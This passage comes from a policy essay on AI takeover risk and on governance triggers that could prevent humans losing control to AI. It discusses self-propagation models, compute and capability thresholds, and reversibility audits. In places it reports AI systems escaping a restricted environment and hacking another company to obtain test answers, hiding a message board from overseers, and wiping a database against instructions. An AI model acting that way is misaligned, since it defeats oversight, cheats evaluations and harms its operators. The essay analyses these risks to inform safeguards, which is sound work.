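Self-propagation is one of the most important unknowns. The table shows where the share settles if k changes and the other inputs stay the same.

| Self-propagation (k) | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.03 | about 34% |
| 1.05 | 100% |

Increasing k by about 4 per cent is enough to change the outcome of the central case to full takeover. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language account of the model, also warns that small changes can do this. Since nobody has measured k nearly that precisely, we can't use the model to predict the outcome.

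Johnston classes any run in which the share ends above 10 per cent as high-risk. He writes that he chose this level "somewhat arbitrarily" and that the exact figure isn't especially meaningful, but that policy should keep the share below some limit. The model also becomes less reliable at high shares, because it leaves out uncooperative systems fighting cooperative ones. But nothing in the equations changes at 10 per cent. On the central path, the share passes that level and levels off at 25 per cent.

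A tipping point is different because the share moves away from it on either side. With k at 1.03, the equations have a tipping point at about 60 per cent. A share somewhat below that drifts back towards 34 per cent, while a share above it keeps rising to 100. With k at 1.05 there is no tipping point, and even a share of 5 per cent eventually grows to 100 unless something else changes. An analyst who watched only the share could therefore be reassured by a figure of 5 per cent when AI was already on course to take over.

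A forecaster can extrapolate a trend to estimate when the share will reach a chosen percentage, but the trend may not continue. On the central path, the share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent in about 2.4 years. Extrapolating from that period with the log-odds formula gives a share of 50 per cent about nine years after the start, but the central path never reaches that level.

A forecaster asked about a tipping point first has to estimate the chance that the world will ever pass one. If she puts it at 40 per cent, she has no median date to report, because she thinks the event will probably never happen. She may also be unable to tell when it has happened. For every run in Johnston's sample that ended well, there was another that ended badly even though the observed misbehaviour in the two runs never differed by more than two percentage points.

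The point of no return in a loss of human control is also hard to locate from a percentage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value describes only the situation being assessed, not whether people could recover from it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses Krook's prediction that human autonomy will go through a "slow and irrevocable decline" until a tipping point at which people lose control of society. If the decline is irrevocable, people pass the point of no return when it starts, perhaps long before any measure of AI power reaches 50 per cent.

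### Changing growth rates and short records

The assumption of constant growth is the weakest part of the log-odds formula. In the example that starts with 1 per cent of output, if the doubling time is two years for the first four years and one year after that, the share reaches 50 per cent after 8.6 years instead of 13.3.

AI progress has recently sped up in this way. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the combined score of Anthropic's models on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026.

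The report quickly changed some forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that by November all the forecasters in his group thought this likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. These revisions show how sensitive the dates are to the growth rate, but faster progress on tests need not make AI's share of power grow proportionally faster. People would still have to hand over decisions, money or weapons to AI systems, or fail to stop the systems from taking them.

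Growth could also slow if chip shortages or new laws limit the use of AI, and falling prices could hold down AI's share of spending even as it did more work. Johnston tested what happens if leakage and self-propagation vary over time. With moderate variation, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10 per cent fell from 35 per cent to between 25 and 29 per cent. Good and bad periods didn't cancel out, because a temporary advantage for uncooperative AI can do lasting damage, while a temporary disadvantage adds little safety.

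The formula doesn't work for a threshold of 100 per cent, because the odds there are infinite. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an earlier forecast, gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than three years. If the odds grew at a constant rate, AI would never be able to automate all tasks. Even reaching 99 per cent in three years would require the odds to double about every four months.

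Growth in one measure can also speed up growth in another, as Kulveit and colleagues expect when companies turn wealth from AI into political influence. Suppose AI's share of decisions starts at 0.1 per cent and its odds double every year, but start doubling every six months once AI produces 10 per cent of output. If AI's share of output grows as in the first example, it reaches 10 per cent after 6.9 years, and AI's share of decisions reaches 50 per cent after 8.4 years instead of 10. Separate forecasts for the two measures would miss this acceleration. Public resistance to AI could slow growth instead.

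Most measures of AI power have too short a history to show which pattern they follow. Even for AI capabilities, which researchers track much more closely, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that several curves predicted past progress about equally well. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, but it could not determine a precise growth rate. One of the curves it tested rises to infinity at a finite date, so curves that look alike over three years can give very different forecasts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR based its first suggestion that progress had sped up on only six data points. Later data supported the suggestion, but a forecaster could reasonably have ignored it at the time.

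The record for AI's economic share is even shorter. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025 put AI at less than 1 per cent of US GDP, and spending on AI services grew about 2.4-fold that year. If the odds grew that fast every year, AI would produce half of US GDP by about 2031. If they doubled only every two years, it would do so by about 2039. A forecaster can't tell from one year of data which date is more accurate, and there isn't yet even a year of data on AI's share of major decisions.

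## Turning a measure into a governance trigger

A government that wants to prevent people from losing control to AI needs a trigger, which is a threshold tied in advance to a required response. Forecasters can wait until after control is lost to check whether a threshold was crossed, but a trigger's threshold must be crossed while people can still act, and it must rest on evidence that someone can collect. Legislators should fix the response beforehand because, once the threshold is crossed, firms and ministries that rely on AI will have reasons to call it a false alarm.

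The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was not a trigger in this sense. No rule required officials to act, and a more divided government might have done nothing.

### Setting the level

The level depends on how long the response takes. If the response takes R years and the odds (AI's share divided by everyone else's) double every D years, then:

odds at the trigger = odds when people lose control ÷ 2^(R/D)

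Suppose people lose control when AI systems settle 50 per cent of major decisions, which is odds of 1, and the odds double every year. A two-year response has to start when the odds are 1/4, a share of 20 per cent. A three-year response has to start at odds of 1/8, or about 11 per cent. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented illustrations unless a named source supplied them.)

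R is the whole time from the change to the end of the response. If auditors publish their figures six months after the change, ministers then argue for six months, and retraining staff takes another year, R is two years.

Errors in the inputs can lower the safe level a great deal.

| Assumptions | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| Two-year response, odds double yearly | 20% |
| The same, but the true odds may be twice the measured odds | 11% |
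| The same as the first row, but the odds may double every six months | 6% |
| Both errors at once | 3% |

Growth can be much faster than this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figures for its own research and development. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26 per cent of this work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The odds grew about 35-fold, doubling roughly once a month. At that rate, the share would rise from 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and hardly any legislature could respond to a 20 per cent trigger in that time. A response that took six months would have to start at 1.5 per cent to be finished before the share reached 50 per cent. These figures measure work at one company rather than power, and two data points are a poor basis for extrapolation.

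GovAI suggests requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their research, and possibly setting a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. A speed limit is a useful addition to a limit on the level, because the level that leaves enough time to respond depends on the speed of growth.

A lower trigger level gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. The next table gives expected losses as multiples of the loss from one false alarm. A miss means the trigger fires too late or not at all.

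| Trigger level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Expected cost if a miss is twice as bad | Expected cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 11% | 35% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 15% | 12% | 0.39 | 1.35 |

The best trigger level is 20 per cent if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 5 per cent if it is ten times as bad. A permanent loss of control would be far more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary round of staff training, but perhaps not that much worse than an unnecessary shutdown of every hospital's AI system. Several triggers therefore make sense, with less disruptive responses such as extra audits at low levels and more disruptive ones at higher levels.

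### Compute thresholds in law

The most common legal trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above either threshold have extra duties, such as assessing and reporting risks.

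The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would use the EU's threshold to trigger a much stronger response. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It has not become law.

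Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so a trigger based on that amount can fire very early. But the amount indicates almost nothing about how much power a model holds, because a model that runs a country's courts counts the same as an identical model that has never been used.

The threshold also goes out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁴ two years later, well below the threshold. In its comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, LawAI accepts that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, much as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is no more natural than 66. It defends thresholds because they keep rules narrow and proportionate, but expects governments will need to update them. This seems right, and it is a reason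 to let a regulator revise the threshold without a new law.

### Dangerous capabilities and "precursor" traits

Sanders and Casar's bill also contains two triggers based on what AI systems can do. The first is superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines partly as the ability to match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the bill's test as beating human performance in most domains, which is a higher bar, so some systems might pass one test and fail the other. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. This comes closer to describing power than any other legal definition discussed here, but testing for it safely would be hard.

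The second is a list of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

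Reason objects that the sponsors said today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This objection is persuasive if the list is meant as an early warning, since a trigger that has already been met can't signal a change. It is weaker if the sponsors want developers to stop now, as their public statements suggest. In that case the list works as a ban, and the debate should be about whether a ban is justified. The wording matters either way, because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

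Self-improvement may become a separate trigger. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Casar wants a short bill on the same subject. Its drafters would need to define the term, which his existing bill uses once without a definition, according to Reason.

AI companies have written capability triggers for themselves. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model whose hacking abilities reach "Critical", the most dangerous rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out such abilities in one of its models. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy,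 improved its security, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

A rule to halt if a model is critical doesn't settle what to do when tests are inconclusive. For dangers this serious, it would be better for the trigger to apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI's response was a partial version of this, but the company itself chose how long the response lasted and what it covered.

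The same case shows that a trigger applied just before release can be too late. Bilge recounts that OpenAI's systems broke out of a restricted environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. Some were still in training, so nobody had yet decided whether to release them.

### Why use capability at all?

Training compute measures an input to one model, and the capability tests measure what a model could do, so none of these triggers measures the power that AI systems hold.

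There are still good reasons to base the trigger on capability. In a sudden takeover, a trigger based on the force that AI systems hold in defiance of orders would fire too late. A model would be able to hack into weapons systems before it controlled them, and developers can test for that ability before anyone gives the model access to anything. Only a few companies build the most capable models, whereas an audit of power would have to cover thousands of firms and ministries. Stopping a model before release also costs less than removing it later from every hospital that uses it.

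The argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment. If AI progress stopped today, and over the next twenty years governments handed most of their decisions to existing systems and let their experienced staff retire, no capability trigger would fire. Sensible rules would therefore use capability triggers to guard against sudden takeover and triggers based on the power AI holds to guard against gradual disempowerment.

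### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux propose rules of the second kind. They want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions (groups that can settle a decision whatever others want) in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy and reversibility each area needs. They also recommend tracking the make-up of these coalitions over time, because each step in a gradual loss of control can look harmless.

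A five-seat committee that decides by majority shows how much the exact minimum matters.

| Seats held by AI systems | Fewest people in any winning group of three | At least one person required | At least two people required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 1 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 3 | 0 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A rule that requires at least one person still allows the committee to move to within one seat of AI control. Requiring two people stops that shift one seat earlier.

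But a town could satisfy either rule with members who approve every AI recommendation unread. One remedy would be to count a person towards the minimum only if they catch a set proportion of errors that auditors plant in the recommendations.

A trigger based on reversibility avoids much of this problem, because a trial without AI is hard to fake. A ministry could be required to switch off its AI systems for two weeks each year. If it couldn't do most of its normal work during that time, it would have to stop automating and start training staff. Organisations would resist the test, probably because it causes some disruption.

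### Degrees of loss of control

Several laws and codes already refer to "loss of control", but they use the term differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two prominent definitions. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control. One incident, in which a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, arguably met the first definition but not the second. A trigger based on the EU definition could fire every week, while one based on the report's definition might fire only when it was too late to respond.

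Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees instead:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The review put the line between the first two degrees of loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

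A damage threshold in dollars is easy to apply after an incident, and it could determine which incidents a government must investigate. But it would make a poor takeover trigger, because the damage has to happen first and a peaceful takeover during an economic boom might do no measurable damage. Stix and colleagues plot incidents by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they use the same cost estimate for both. As a result, their graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a permanent loss of control that causes little financial damage. They also leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is too uncertain.

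Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful here. Society reaches this state when AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. Either misaligned goals or a malfunction could be the cause, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger entirely. An organisation can see the permissions it grants a system, unlike the system's goals. A regulator could require a review whenever an AI system gains an authority such as shutting down part of the electricity grid without a person's approval.

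### Placing the point of no return

The calculation of trigger levels assumed that people lose control at a 50 per cent share, but they could lose it at a lower or higher share. Greenblatt's definition of takeover-capable AI offers another way to place the point of no return, after which people can no longer restore their control. An AI system meets the definition once human-run institutions could not plausibly do enough within a few months to prevent a plausible takeover.

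Greenblatt's earlier test was whether an AI system would have a better than 25 per cent chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. A critic pointed out that existing systems might already pass, because a leading AI company or a hostile state would have an enormous advantage if it were the only one with AI, even if its current models were modest. The newer definition is based on what people could do in the world as it is. It covers both an AI system that acts alone and a group of people who could use AI to seize power almost immediately. Greenblatt counts delaying a takeover as preventing it, since no government could be sure of permanently stopping a determined rival from building powerful AI.

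On this definition, the point of no return depends on institutions as well as on AI. If a country has rehearsed shutting down its data centres and can feed its population without them, it reaches the point later than a country with the same AI systems and no such preparations. The point could also come at almost any share of power. A country might be past it when AI systems settle only 5 per cent of decisions, if those systems could take over its weapons. In another country, people might still be able to dismiss AI systems that settle 60 per cent.

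Governments could run exercises to estimate how close they are to being unable to regain control from AI systems. Officials would get a realistic scenario and a few simulated months to regain control from a team of experts playing the AI systems. The results would be rough, because nobody knows how more capable systems would behave. A trigger has to fire well before officials start losing these exercises, because a legislature that takes two years to act needs more than a few months' warning.

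### How triggers fail

**Gaming the measure.** A developer can avoid a limit of 10²⁵ operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴. A company can also lower an AI share by inflating the total. Suppose AI systems settle 300 of a bank's 1,000 major decisions, a share of 30 per cent. If the bank reclassifies 2,000 routine human approvals as major, the share falls to 10 per cent, even though AI systems still settle the same 300 decisions. Outsiders should therefore determine which decisions count as major and choose at random which ones to audit.

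If no single AI system may make more than 10 per cent of a ministry's decisions, the ministry could still let AI systems make 30 per cent by giving 7.5 per cent to each of four systems. A limit on the total share made by AI systems would prevent this.

Auditors can't count holdings that stay hidden from them. Bilge reports that the AI systems involved in the Hugging Face attack had built a hidden message board inside OpenAI, which the company didn't notice for months. GovAI suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, which would help, but they might still miss things, as OpenAI's own staff did. A rule could also treat a refusal to allow an inspection as if the limit had been passed, because the companies with the most to hide would otherwise have the most reason to refuse.

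Regulators may come to depend on the AI they regulate. An agency may need AI to read thousands of audit reports, and the response to a trigger may be to switch off that same AI. Testing can also create dependence, since the compute Anthropic promised the US government after the June order could lead officials to rely on a company they regulate. Agencies could check their dependence by taking their own readings once a year with every AI system switched off. Where that is impossible, they could at least use a model from a company they aren't auditing.

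**Concentrating power.** Whoever enforces the response gains power. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would decide which companies may build advanced AI, approve models before public release, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An administration could keep a dangerous system for its own use, or exempt a favoured company, whose lead would grow while everyone else was paused. Casar replies to critics of regulation that no other industry sets its own rules according to its appetite for risk. That is a fair argument for having a regulator, but it doesn't show that one department should hold all these powers.

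The rule for ending a response matters for the same reason. The bill's pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, so a president could prolong it by not hiring anyone, or end it while the danger remained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades. That condition is closer to the purpose of a pause, but somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Letting courts review that judgment and publishing the measurements behind it would make abuse harder.

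### One trigger under two measures

Suppose a legislature wants to keep human control of its national government. It fixes one response:

*If the measure passes its limit in two audits in a row, six months apart, ministries may give no further major decisions to AI systems. They must train enough staff within two years to run every essential service without AI. The restriction ends after two audits in a row within the limit. Ministers may not grant exemptions, and anyone affected may challenge an audit in court.*

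The first version measures decisions, and its limit comes from the formula. Retraining takes two years and the second audit adds six months, so R is 2.5 years. If people lose control at 50 per cent and the odds double every year, the trigger odds are 1 ÷ 2^2.5, or about 0.18, which is a share of 15 per cent. If the legislature had not allowed for the second audit, it would have set the limit at 20 per cent and finished six months too late.

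The second version measures reversibility. A country passes the limit if, during a two-week trial without AI, staff at any essential ministry can do less than 75 per cent of its normal work. In the imaginary country below, both measures get steadily worse.

| Year | Major decisions settled by AI | Normal work possible without AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% | 78% | Neither limit passed |
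| 2 | 11% | 70% | First failed reversibility trial |
| 2.5 | 15% | 60% | Reversibility trigger fires; first audit over the decisions limit |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | Decisions trigger fires |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | People lose control if nobody has responded |

The reversibility trigger fires six months earlier here because the ministries cut staff faster than they handed over major decisions. The decisions trigger leaves exactly the two years the response needs, so one strike at a training college could make the response late.

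If ministries in another country keep a trained reserve that can always do 90 per cent of the work, the reversibility trigger never fires, but the decisions trigger still fires in year 3. This is a false alarm if officials are willing to take decisions back, but a correct one if AI advice has persuaded them never to, because the government then won't use its trained staff. In a third country, AI systems settle only 5 per cent of major decisions but nobody else can pay pensions, so only the reversibility trigger fires.

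The legislature could let either measure trigger the response, because training staff who turn out not to be needed does fairly little harm. If the response were to shut down every AI system in government, requiring both would be better.
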